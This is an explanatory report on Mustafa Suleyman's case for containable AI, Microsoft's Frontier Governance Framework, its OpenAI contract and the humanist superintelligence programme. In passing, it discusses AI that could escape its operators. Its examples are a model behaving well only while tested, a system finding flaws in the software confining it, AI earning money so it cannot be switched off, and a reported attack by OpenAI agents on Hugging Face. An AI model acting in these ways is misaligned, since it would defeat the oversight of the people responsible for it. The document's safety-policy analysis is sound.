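# Mustafa Suleyman's Calls for Controllable AI and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

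## Microsoft's own AI models and the rules written for them

Mustafa Suleyman is the chief executive of Microsoft AI, which trains Microsoft's own AI models. Since 2023 he has argued in public that nobody should build AI that people cannot contain, that acts with a high degree of autonomy, or that improves itself. Microsoft also has a written policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it first published in February 2025 and revised in February 2026. (OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document.) Whether the policy meets the standard Suleyman argues for had little practical importance until late 2025, because until then a contract kept Microsoft from building the kind of AI he was warning about.

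### Suleyman's job

Before joining Microsoft, Suleyman co-founded two AI companies, DeepMind and Inflection. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft's chairman and chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that Suleyman would head a new organisation called Microsoft AI and report directly to him (Nadella, 2024, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*). Karén Simonyan, Inflection's chief scientist, became chief scientist of the new organisation, and several of their colleagues also joined. Suleyman's job mostly covered consumer products, including the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, remained in charge of company-wide AI strategy, including partnerships.

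In two memos of 17 March 2026, which Microsoft published together as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman announced that Jacob Andreou would take over Copilot and report to Nadella. Suleyman kept his title and wrote that the new structure would let him "focus all my energy on our Superintelligence efforts". Suleyman, who warns about uncontrollable AI, now works mainly on building very capable AI. Over the next five years, this means training large models for Microsoft, including models cheap enough to run inside its products.

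Suleyman still held the post in September 2026, when Herrera interviewed him about safety (*Microsoft AI chief*, 2026). On 1 October, Millward reported a reshuffle on the Copilot and Office side of the company (*Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, 2026).

### What the contract with OpenAI allowed

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling products built on its technology. At some point it also accepted limits on what it could build itself. Neither company has published the full contract, so the details come from reporters and from Suleyman. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the deal barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and capped the size of model it could train. OpenAI's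 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The cap was set in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Goldman and Kahn give no figure for it, but Suleyman told them it was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* attributes the 2030 end date to a Wall Street Journal report.

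Microsoft trained only small models in those years. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* mentions smaller language models and systems for images and voice, and The Decoder names the Phi family of cheaper language models. According to The Decoder, Suleyman also had trouble replicating OpenAI's models after he arrived. He reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, at one point directly to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

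The bar ended on 28 October 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced new terms that allow it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared that AGI exists, the resulting models are still subject to compute thresholds. Microsoft described those thresholds as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. The published terms set no such limit on models that Microsoft builds without OpenAI's property. Nine days later, Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team and its goal of "humanist superintelligence", his name for very capable AI that stays limited and subordinate to people.

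The bar is separate from another term of the same contract, usually called the AGI clause, which dealt with what Microsoft would lose if *OpenAI* reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces that clause from 2019. Under the original version, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived, and OpenAI's board would decide when that was. In 2023 the companies added a financial test based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion in all. The October 2025 deal required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. It also let Microsoft keep its rights to models and products through 2032, whether or not AGI arrived, but Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue still lasted only until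 AGI.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and so does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are surely right about the revenue share. But two other terms of October 2025 also depended on AGI: the compute thresholds, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was to end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft mentioned neither in the April announcement, so both may still be in force.

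### Why the contract matters for Microsoft's safety rules

While the bar lasted, "Microsoft's frontier models" mostly meant OpenAI's models running on Microsoft's computers. (A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what current AI can do.) Microsoft (2023) described the division of labour to the British government that October, ahead of the first international AI safety summit. OpenAI developed the models under its own policies. The two companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one went to a joint Deployment Safety Board before release. Teams from both companies documented for the board the risks they had found and what they had done about them, with adversarial testing and outside evaluation where they thought it appropriate. GPT-4 went through this process. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product rather than the model. The submission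 describes Microsoft's own large models as ones that "may be trained by Microsoft".

Microsoft published the first version of the Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, eight months before the bar lifted, when it had few frontier models of its own to apply it to. Training its own frontier models means Microsoft has to make decisions that OpenAI used to make, such as whether to continue a training run that has produced something dangerous. The February 2026 revision is therefore more informative, because Microsoft wrote it knowing that it was free to build such models.

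Microsoft's own models also arrived sooner than Suleyman had suggested. In November 2025 he told Axios that it would be "a good year or two" before his team was producing frontier models. Seven months later, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported on such models, although a headline is weak evidence that they are frontier models.

### What a frontier safety framework is

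Microsoft's policy is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. Such frameworks barely existed before 2023, and the first company to try one out did so in September of that year. METR, the nonprofit that first proposed the idea, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

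On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which extended to more companies a practice that a few had already adopted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Microsoft among the sixteen, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a framework naming the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless it is reduced. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, and to give details of the thresholds before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025, which explains why the first version of Microsoft's framework is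 dated February.

The frameworks differ a good deal, but most work in roughly the same way. The developer starts from a route to disaster, such as a novice using a model to make a biological weapon, and sets a *capability threshold*, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make that route possible. It then runs *evaluations* to test whether a model is near the threshold. These should draw out everything the model can do, because an inadequate test can make a dangerous model look safe. If the model is near or over the threshold, the developer applies *mitigations*. It tightens security so that nobody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and adds safeguards against misuse by people who have access to the model. Finally, a *rule for stopping* covers cases where the mitigations are not good enough.

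OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model that reaches its "High" threshold. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Safeguards during development are important for AI that might act on its own or speed up AI research, because such a model could do damage inside the company that made it. Meta's framework has the bluntest stopping rule of those METR quotes. If a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, Meta will stop development.

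All twelve of the policies METR compared include safeguards on deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Microsoft's policy sets both kinds of condition, and is one of six that contain all nine elements METR looked for. The other five are those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. METR recorded whether each element was present, so a vague threshold counts as much as a precise one.

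The dangers that most often get a threshold are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Microsoft's list covers all three, but widens the first to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and places the third under a broader heading, "advanced autonomy". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps this list short by assigning risks that threaten neither national security nor public safety at scale to the company's general AI governance programme.

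### Who can be held to what

Three kinds of text recur in any account of Suleyman and Microsoft, and they differ in who is accountable for them.

Suleyman told Herrera in September 2026 that coordination between the leading labs would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. That statement commits only Suleyman, and only loosely. Readers can ask him about it later, and Nadella, as his boss, can do more to hold him to it. But the interview doesn't oblige Microsoft to disclose anything, and Suleyman does not run the whole company. When Microsoft described its AI governance in 2023, its senior body for hard decisions was a Responsible AI Council led by Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, neither of whom works for Suleyman.

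A company policy such as the Frontier Governance Framework commits Microsoft itself, though perhaps not firmly. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and some signatories seem not to have kept them. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed, but METR could list only twelve published policies, with none from IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung or Zhipu.

California's Senate Bill 53 has since given these documents some legal force. It requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework for its frontier models, so a company in that category breaks the law if it ignores its own framework. The duty applies to the developer's own frontier models, which makes it more relevant to Microsoft now that the company is training some. However, the requirement is weakened because the company writes the framework it must obey and can revise it. All twelve policies in METR's comparison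 provide for updates.

A code for model behaviour describes how a model should act, including what it should refuse and when it should defer to a person. Microsoft AI published one, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, in September 2026 as a draft for consultation, so it is not yet a commitment. The developer is responsible for any breach of such a code, since a model cannot be held to account. Outsiders can check compliance with a code more easily than with a safety framework, because anyone with access to the model can compare its behaviour with the text. An outsider who wants to know whether Microsoft tested a model properly before release depends largely on what Microsoft chooses to publish.

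### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Suleyman begins arguing in public that nobody should build AI that people cannot contain. |
| September 2023 | The first frontier safety framework appears. |
| October 2023 | Microsoft describes its joint safety board with OpenAI to the British government. |
| 19 March 2024 | Suleyman joins Microsoft as chief executive of Microsoft AI. |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies, Microsoft among them, sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. |
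| February 2025 | Microsoft publishes the first version of its Frontier Governance Framework. |
| 28 October 2025 | A new agreement with OpenAI frees Microsoft to pursue AGI. |
| 6 November 2025 | Suleyman announces the MAI Superintelligence Team and "humanist superintelligence". |
| February 2026 | Microsoft revises the framework. |
| 17 March 2026 | Suleyman hands over Copilot to concentrate on frontier models. |
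| 27 April 2026 | Microsoft and OpenAI amend their agreement again, and Microsoft's licence becomes non-exclusive. |
| June 2026 | Microsoft launches in-house models that the press describes as frontier models. |
| September 2026 | Microsoft AI publishes its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for consultation. |
| December 2026 | The February 2026 version of the framework is still the current one. |

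## What Suleyman has said about AI that cannot be contained

Suleyman made his case at length in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he and Bhaskar published while he was running Inflection, before he joined Microsoft. The book defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". They worry most about AI and synthetic biology, which means designing new organisms or redesigning existing ones. Much of what Suleyman has said since then draws on the book, but he now tends to use "containment" more narrowly, which affects what Microsoft can promise.

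### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman's argument starts from the fact that technologies spread. Almost every important invention, from the plough to the telephone, has become cheaper and easier to use and ended up everywhere, and its makers have lost control of it along the way. *FROM THE PAGE* (Rowe, 2025) reprints the passage in which Suleyman gives his examples. Thomas Edison thought people would use the phonograph to record their thoughts and to help the blind, and he was horrified that most of them wanted music. Refrigerator makers never set out to damage the ozone layer. Suleyman calls this tendency to spread, with effects that nobody can predict or control, the containment problem.

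Governments have managed to hold back a few technologies. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) attributes the ban on CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, partly to cheaper and safer substitutes. Chemical weapons have limited advantages and many drawbacks, so a country gives up little by renouncing them. Nuclear weapons are among the most contained technologies in history, according to Wally Boston's summary of Suleyman's book, but somebody may still steal or build one. AI doesn't fit these cases well because it has no obvious substitute and whoever leads in it gains a great deal commercially and militarily.

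Suleyman and Bhaskar list four features that make AI and synthetic biology harder to contain than earlier inventions. Both technologies are general-purpose, improve very quickly, and are increasingly autonomous. Their effects are also asymmetric, meaning that a few people can do enormous damage. Suleyman recalls a seminar at which a professor described the falling price of machines that print DNA and concluded that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Only autonomy has to do with AI escaping its operators. The other three features would make AI hard to contain even if every system did exactly what its user asked.

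Incentives also make containment difficult, because states compete with one another, companies expect huge profits, and researchers publish their work openly. Suleyman therefore thinks a moratorium is unlikely, since he can't see what would persuade a government or a corporation to give up such power unilaterally. He also thinks a ban would be dangerous, because societies that stop developing technology tend to lose the ability to solve their problems. The book's "dilemma" is that leaving the technology open risks catastrophe, while controlling it tightly enough risks a surveillance state, since strict enforcement could require watching everyone all the time.

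Lily Jamali of Marketplace (2023) asked Suleyman whether he was arguing for containment while also arguing that it was, to some extent, impossible. That is a fair reading of his book, whose first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and whose thirteenth is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". The second claim rests on how bad the alternative would be, which is a reason to try but not evidence that trying will work. Suleyman acknowledges this, writing that nobody yet has a plan and that he would like nothing more than to be wrong about how hard containment is.

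### The measures he proposed

The book ends with ten steps that start in the laboratory and extend outwards to treaties. The technical steps include a safety research programme on the scale of the Apollo missions, a legal minimum for the share of research budgets that companies spend on safety, a reliable off switch, and audits in which outsiders attack a system to find its faults. Suleyman also wants governments to use choke points. A handful of companies design and make advanced chips, and a few more dominate cloud computing, so pressure on them could slow development and allow more time to build defences.

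The outer steps are more political. Developers would have to show that their products are safe, and companies would adopt legal forms that include a social purpose alongside profit. Governments would license advanced AI, tax automation and build their own expertise. An international treaty would resemble the one on nuclear weapons, with an AI Audit Authority to check on developers. The remaining steps are public pressure, a culture in which engineers admit failures, and coherence, by which Suleyman means that the other steps have to work together.

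Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that Suleyman wanted governments to license powerful AI systems to ensure humanity's survival, a proposal he took to Washington. But he did not think law would be enough. In the article he drew from the book, he argues that regulators legislate for what they can anticipate, and that rules do not stop accidents or determined criminals. He also sees a conflict between governments' desire to restrain the technology and their desire to lead in it. His example is China, which regulates civilian AI strictly but, according to Western defence officials, places no meaningful barriers on military AI.

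A review in Issues in Science and Technology found the book "ultimately unsatisfying" and singled out its policy proposals as problematic. Several of the ten steps need rival governments to cooperate, but Suleyman's own account of their incentives gives little reason to expect that they will. The plan is also hard to test because it requires all the steps to work together, so its defenders could blame any failure on whichever step was missing.

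### The capabilities he warns about

Suleyman is more specific about what AI should not be able to do. Since 2023, his examples have included recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Business Insider reported that he told *MIT Technology Review* that year that we should rule it out, that nobody would want an AI to update its own code "without you having oversight", and that perhaps this should be a licensed activity. In ForkLog's account of the same interview, he recommended extreme caution, if not ruling it out for the foreseeable future. Within one answer, he moved from a prohibition to a temporary one, and then to conditions under which self-improvement might be acceptable.

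His other early statements are no firmer. UC Santa Barbara quotes him proposing to ban AI electioneering and digital counterfeits of people, but to allow "limited recursive self-improvement".

He also did not think the danger was close. In September 2023 he told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global problems, that he saw no evidence that developers had to slow down because of runaway self-improvement. He sharply distinguished models that are dangerous in themselves from models that help malicious people do harm at scale. He was building the technology while warning about it, as he is now, and 80,000 Hours listed among the interview's topics whether it was dangerous for Inflection to train models far larger than GPT-4.

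By December 2025, the list had three capabilities. Suleyman told Bloomberg that AI might come to set its own goals, improve its own code and act autonomously, probably within five years or perhaps ten. He wanted developers to approach these capabilities cautiously, with more audits and more government involvement, and to declare publicly how close they were to each one. He did not call for a ban on any of the three.

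In the same interview, Suleyman was looking forward to AI agents. He was "pretty certain" that within a year people would be able to buy their Christmas presents through one. An experimental version of Copilot could already type into a browser and click buttons, and he thought it was safe because it asks the user's permission before taking the next action. So when he objects to AI that acts "autonomously", he seems to mean AI that acts without anyone's permission, however long or short the task. It is hard for a company to keep to this limit, because an agent becomes more useful the less often it has to ask.

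In September 2026, Suleyman told the BBC that AI without proper controls could become a "silicon species" competing with humans, according to Hunt (2026), in *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*. He had in mind AI that sets its own goals, earns its own money and owns its own assets, according to The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival 'silicon species'* (2026). Money and property matter because an AI that can pay for its own computers no longer depends on the people who might switch it off. Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a 'New Silicon Species', Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026) reports that he also opposes treating AI systems as conscious beings with rights or interests of their own. Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) connects the warning to a personal essay in which he criticised Anthropic's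 approach.

That autumn, he also wrote in a long post on X that developers must stop before AI becomes conscious, as Knudsen (2026) reported in *Microsofts KI-sjef* on 5 November. He comes closest to an absolute ban when he discusses AI with a life and interests of its own, whereas he has usually left room for oversight of AI that improves itself or works unsupervised. Consciousness is also the hardest of these to detect, because scientists have no agreed test for it.

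### The pledge of December 2025

A month after Microsoft announced its humanist superintelligence programme, Suleyman told Mishal Husain in a Bloomberg interview (2025) that the company would not go on developing a system with the potential to "run away from us" until "we can prove that it will remain safe". He presented this as Microsoft's position as well as his own.

Reporters described the pledge in weaker terms than Suleyman did. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) described a promise to halt work that posed a threat to people. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* described a promise to stop if AI begins to threaten humanity. A company following either version would continue until it saw danger. Under Suleyman's wording, it would stop as soon as a system had the potential to escape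 control, even if the danger was uncertain, and would not resume until it had proof of safety.

That standard may be impossible to meet if taken literally. Nobody knows how to prove that a system more capable than its makers will stay safe, and Suleyman had just told Husain it was "very uncertain" how anyone would contain and align one. Either Microsoft will stop development well before it reaches such systems, or Suleyman is using "prove" to mean something looser, such as good results on demanding tests.

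Husain then asked whether Suleyman would hold back a superintelligence product until he was confident that people could control it. Suleyman agreed, and called containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites — red lines". Oddly, this requires less for releasing a system (confidence, Husain's word) than for continuing to develop it (proof). He was speaking without a script, so it would be unfair to read much into the difference, but Microsoft would have to resolve it in writing before anyone could apply the pledge. The natural place to do that is the rule on pausing development in its Frontier Governance Framework.

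Suleyman also called his position novel for the industry, which is an exaggeration. Most of the company policies METR compared already set conditions for halting development. His demand for proof beforehand is more unusual.

Suleyman sounded calmer about regulation than he had in 2023, and Husain told him so. In his book and in an article for *Foreign Affairs*, he had called for international bodies modelled on those for climate change, financial stability and arms control. He replied that he still wanted them and that work had to start now because they take so long to build. But he saw no catastrophic harm yet and no need for "emergency regulation". He welcomed the European Union's talks on winding back parts of its AI Act as a sign that regulators listen to feedback.

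### Why he puts containment before alignment

Suleyman thinks the industry confuses containment, which limits what an AI system can do, with alignment, which shapes what it tries to do so that it pursues what its developers and users intend. In a post on X that had appeared by early January 2026, quoted in the news article *Microsoft AI CEO*, he wrote, "Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely."

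There is a good case for putting containment before alignment. If developers get alignment slightly wrong but have kept the system contained, they can notice the mistake, shut the system down and retrain it. If they relied on alignment alone, they may not get a second attempt. Limits are also easier to inspect than motives. An engineer can check whether a model has access to the internet, but can only infer its goals from its behaviour, and a model might behave well only while it is being tested.

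"Asking nicely" undersells alignment, because training changes how a model behaves across millions of conversations. Containment also gets harder as systems become more capable. A system that is better at finding software flaws than the people containing it may find one in the software that confines it, and much then depends on what the system is trying to do. Containment also has a commercial cost that alignment mostly lacks, since every restriction on what an agent can access makes it less useful to paying customers. In the Bloomberg interview, Suleyman's answer was to require both, so "containment first" is a claim about the order in which they should come.

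Suleyman has also changed what he means by "containment". In *The Coming Wave*, a society contains a technology through laws and treaties as well as engineering, which one company cannot do alone. In the post on X, a developer contains a particular system, which a company can do with its own.

### Pace and coordination in autumn 2026

Herrera interviewed Suleyman in September 2026, when the AI industry was in some turmoil. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had then published a plan for slowing AI down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had hinted at a forthcoming agreement between laboratories.

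Suleyman said that models had advanced at a tremendous pace, and cited a recent attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nine months earlier he had told Bloomberg that he saw no sign of AI "operating autonomously", and had estimated that such abilities were some years away. Agents breaking into another company's systems is at least a partial example of that autonomy. His estimate now looks too long, and the public declarations he asked for in December have become more urgent.

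In September he mainly asked the leading laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to third parties, a request similar to the earlier one. Disclosure would let outsiders know when to worry, but it would not slow anyone down on its own, and it is less strict than the government licences he sought in 2023.

Although Suleyman was asking the industry to unite, he declined to say whether Microsoft was involved in any forthcoming safety pact. There may be an innocent reason for his silence, since AI executives have suggested that a joint slowdown without the government's consent could break American antitrust law. When Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic, Suleyman responded with a list of real obstacles: finding a neutral third party, deciding what an embedded evaluator would do, setting a start date, and settling the details with regulators.

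Herrera also asked him about an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI has more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Suleyman called it "not really a helpful frame". He has still warned that AI could become a "catastrophic threat to human civilization", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*. In *The Coming Wave* he argued that even a slim chance of disaster requires urgent attention. By that reasoning, a developer should do much the same thing now whether the figure is 2% or 20%. But a number does help in deciding how much benefit to give up for safety, and Suleyman has offered no alternative.

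*On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), published on 18 November in Microsoft's magazine The Humanist Review, is a conversation between Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had praised *The Coming Wave* when it came out. They discussed whether far greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. This bears on containment because people can hardly supervise a system whose work they cannot follow.

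### How anyone would recognise an uncontainable AI

Suleyman addressed containment most fully in September 2023, when he published nine questions for judging how easily people can contain a technology. AI rates as hard to contain on most of them.

| Question | Easier to contain if | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is it general-purpose? | It has one specific use | General-purpose |
| Is it physical or digital? | It is physical | Digital |
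| Is it getting cheaper and simpler? | It stays expensive | Much cheaper |
| Are there alternatives? | Safe substitutes exist | Narrower systems, for some uses |
| Can a small actor do great harm? | Harm needs large forces | Yes, through cyberattacks for example |
| Can it learn or operate without oversight? | It needs human intervention by design | Increasingly |
| Does it bring geopolitical advantage? | The advantage is small | A large advantage |
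| Does it favour attack or defence? | It favours defence | Unsettled |
| Is it hard to make? | Materials and skills are scarce | Yes at the frontier, because few firms make advanced chips |

The row on cost shows how his emphasis has moved. In 2023 he treated falling prices as a warning sign. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that querying one of the best models cost 90% less than two years earlier, and he offered this as good news because "everybody gets access". Wide access is the main benefit of cheap AI, but it is also the reason *The Coming Wave* gives for thinking that nobody can contain AI.

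The questions work reasonably well for comparing AI with fighter jets or refrigerants, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to stop a particular training run. They have no thresholds and apply to AI as a whole, so they cannot separate a safe model from one that might "run away". The December pledge has the same problem. Suleyman has not publicly said what would show that a system has the potential to escape control, who would judge it, or what would count as proof of safety, so two people at Microsoft could both accept the pledge and disagree about whether it already applies to one of the company's models.

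His list of capabilities is a better starting point, because a tester can give a model an AI research task and see how much of it the model completes unaided. The capability thresholds in a frontier safety framework then define how much is too much.

### What one company's restraint can achieve

Suleyman's own book contains the main objection to his pledge. In it, he could not see how anyone would persuade corporations to give up such powerful technology unilaterally, and he expected many others to race ahead whatever regulators did. Two years later, he promised something close to that unilateral restraint on Microsoft's behalf. If Microsoft stopped, its competitors could carry on, so the world would still have the technology.

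Suleyman has never claimed that one company would be enough. The book calls for a social and political response, "not merely individual efforts", that begins with him and his peers. In December 2025 he said that everybody in the industry had to sign up to the same red lines. Microsoft's restraint is therefore supposed to work by example, and there is some precedent for that, since safety frameworks spread quickly after the first company tried one. But halting a model that has cost billions of dollars is much harder than publishing a framework. Open Magazine reports doubts that a safety pledge can survive pressure from shareholders and from rivals such as Meta. Suleyman replies that Microsoft has spent 50 years earning a reputation for care, which it could lose.

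Suleyman's pledge covers only systems that Microsoft develops, but the company also has influence as a supplier of computing power. He told Bloomberg that its primary business is building data centres and providing them to third parties, and *The Coming Wave* identifies cloud computing as a choke point. He did not say that Microsoft would refuse computing power to a customer developing a system that might run away.

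Husain raised the case of Israel's Ministry of Defense, which shows how difficult such refusals can be. Microsoft had disabled some services the ministry used after *The Guardian* reported that they might be supporting mass surveillance. Microsoft had at first said it had no evidence that the ministry was breaking its terms of service. Suleyman thanked the newspaper for its reporting and conceded that such controls are hard. He said the most Microsoft could do was audit its systems and remove violators as quickly as possible.

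## The humanist superintelligence programme of November 2025

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published on 6 November 2025, Suleyman (2025) describes the kind of AI he wants Microsoft to build. He uses "AGI" for AI that matches people at all tasks and "superintelligence" for AI that goes far beyond them. His humanist version would work on particular problems, mostly within one domain at a time, and people would set limits on it. He does not want "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

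In the essay, Suleyman restates his argument about containment and makes the task sound even harder. People would have to keep containing and aligning a system as it improved, and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to this. He therefore proposes building a system that needs less containment, which is the main new idea in the programme.

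### Endless improvement and the "race to AGI"

Project Syndicate published a shorter version that month, Suleyman's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). According to its opening summary, developers must avoid at all costs systems that can "endlessly improve and adopt their own purposes". An editor may have written that line, but in the full text, available as Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026), Suleyman also rejects building a system that can improve without end and "run away with itself".

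The shorter article is looser on autonomy, ruling out "total autonomy" where the essay ruled out "high degrees" of it. An agent that worked alone for a month and then reported to its owner would arguably break the essay's rule but not the article's.

On the day the essay appeared, Suleyman told Axios that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI) and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". This is consistent with the essay only if Microsoft means to stop at some point or to keep people in charge of each round of improvement. In 2023 he had likewise wanted to allow a limited form of RSI. But someone who read only the essay would not guess that Microsoft was pursuing it.

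Suleyman also rejects "narratives about a race to AGI", but he objects to AGI as a goal in itself, not to speed. He told Axios that he and his colleagues were "accelerationists" who wanted technology to go as fast as possible within some constraints, and he writes that he wants his team to be the best place in the world to build AI. He admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster. He calls this a collective action problem, which fairly describes a race that a company can be in even if it disapproves of racing.

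### The three applications

The essay describes three uses for humanist superintelligence. The first is a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one, which would help people learn and get things done, and push back when that was in their interest. The second is "medical superintelligence", which Suleyman expects within a few years. It would diagnose the full range of illnesses at an expert level and help hospitals plan and predict. The third is clean energy. Suleyman predicts cheap, abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, with AI helping to design batteries and new materials, run power grids, remove carbon from the air and perhaps make fusion work.

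Of the three systems Suleyman wants to build, only the medical one looks much like a single-domain system. A companion that helps with whatever its owner is doing has to be a general assistant. An AI that made breakthroughs in everything on the energy list would be close to a general scientist. So the argument that narrow systems are safer does not obviously apply to the other two.

### The team and the price of control

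Suleyman leads the MAI Superintelligence Team, and Karén Simonyan and other senior researchers joined it. On the team's recruitment page, *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, Suleyman (2025) called the team small and listed five areas for hiring: pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), post-training (the later stage that shapes how a model behaves), multimodal models, infrastructure and products. A company would need these areas to train general-purpose models. Safety is not listed separately, but the team may still work on alignment, since much of that work happens in post-training. Containment mostly consists of restrictions around a model, and it does not obviously fit into any of the five areas.

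In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reports Suleyman saying that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be "a crazy suicide mission" and that developers would have to give up some capability so that people stay in control. For example, AI models compute with long columns of numbers that people cannot read, but people need to be able to control models in words they understand. A developer might therefore make models write out their reasoning and their messages to one another, even if passing numbers would be faster. Suleyman called the trade-off "very tough". He did not indicate how much capability Microsoft would give up, or whether it would still do so if a competitor did not.

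### Why a narrower system should be easier to control

The essay states its technical idea in one sentence, saying that a series of focused systems would pose less severe alignment and containment problems than a general one. It does not spell out the reasoning, but a chess engine illustrates it. The engine can beat any human player, yet nobody worries about containing it. It contains no information about anything except chess, and it can only output moves. Testers can judge those moves against a clear standard, and the engine cannot behave differently when tested because it has no concept of a tester.

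A developer could build a more useful system and keep some of this safety in two ways. It could train a model on a single domain, so that the model never acquires other abilities, or put a general-purpose model inside software that lets it do only one job. The general-purpose model still has all its other abilities, so safety depends on whether the software reliably restricts it and on who can run the same model without that software.

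Training a model on only one domain does more to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse, which was a large part of Suleyman's worry in *The Coming Wave*. A model trained only on biology might have no way of escaping its operators, but a user could still learn from it how to make a virus more infectious.

### How MAI-DxO diagnoses a patient

Suleyman's own example of domain-specific superintelligence is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), so it is a fair test of the argument. The software directs a language model through the steps of a diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues, including Suleyman, tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

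Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", holds the full file and releases a finding only when the system asks for it. If the system orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the system was on the wrong track. Another model marks the final diagnosis out of five. A score of four or more counts as correct, on the grounds that the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

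In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for errors.

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a case in which this helped. The patient had been falling for months, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and loose teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disorders, ordered a string of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an old gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, proposed scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C blood test.

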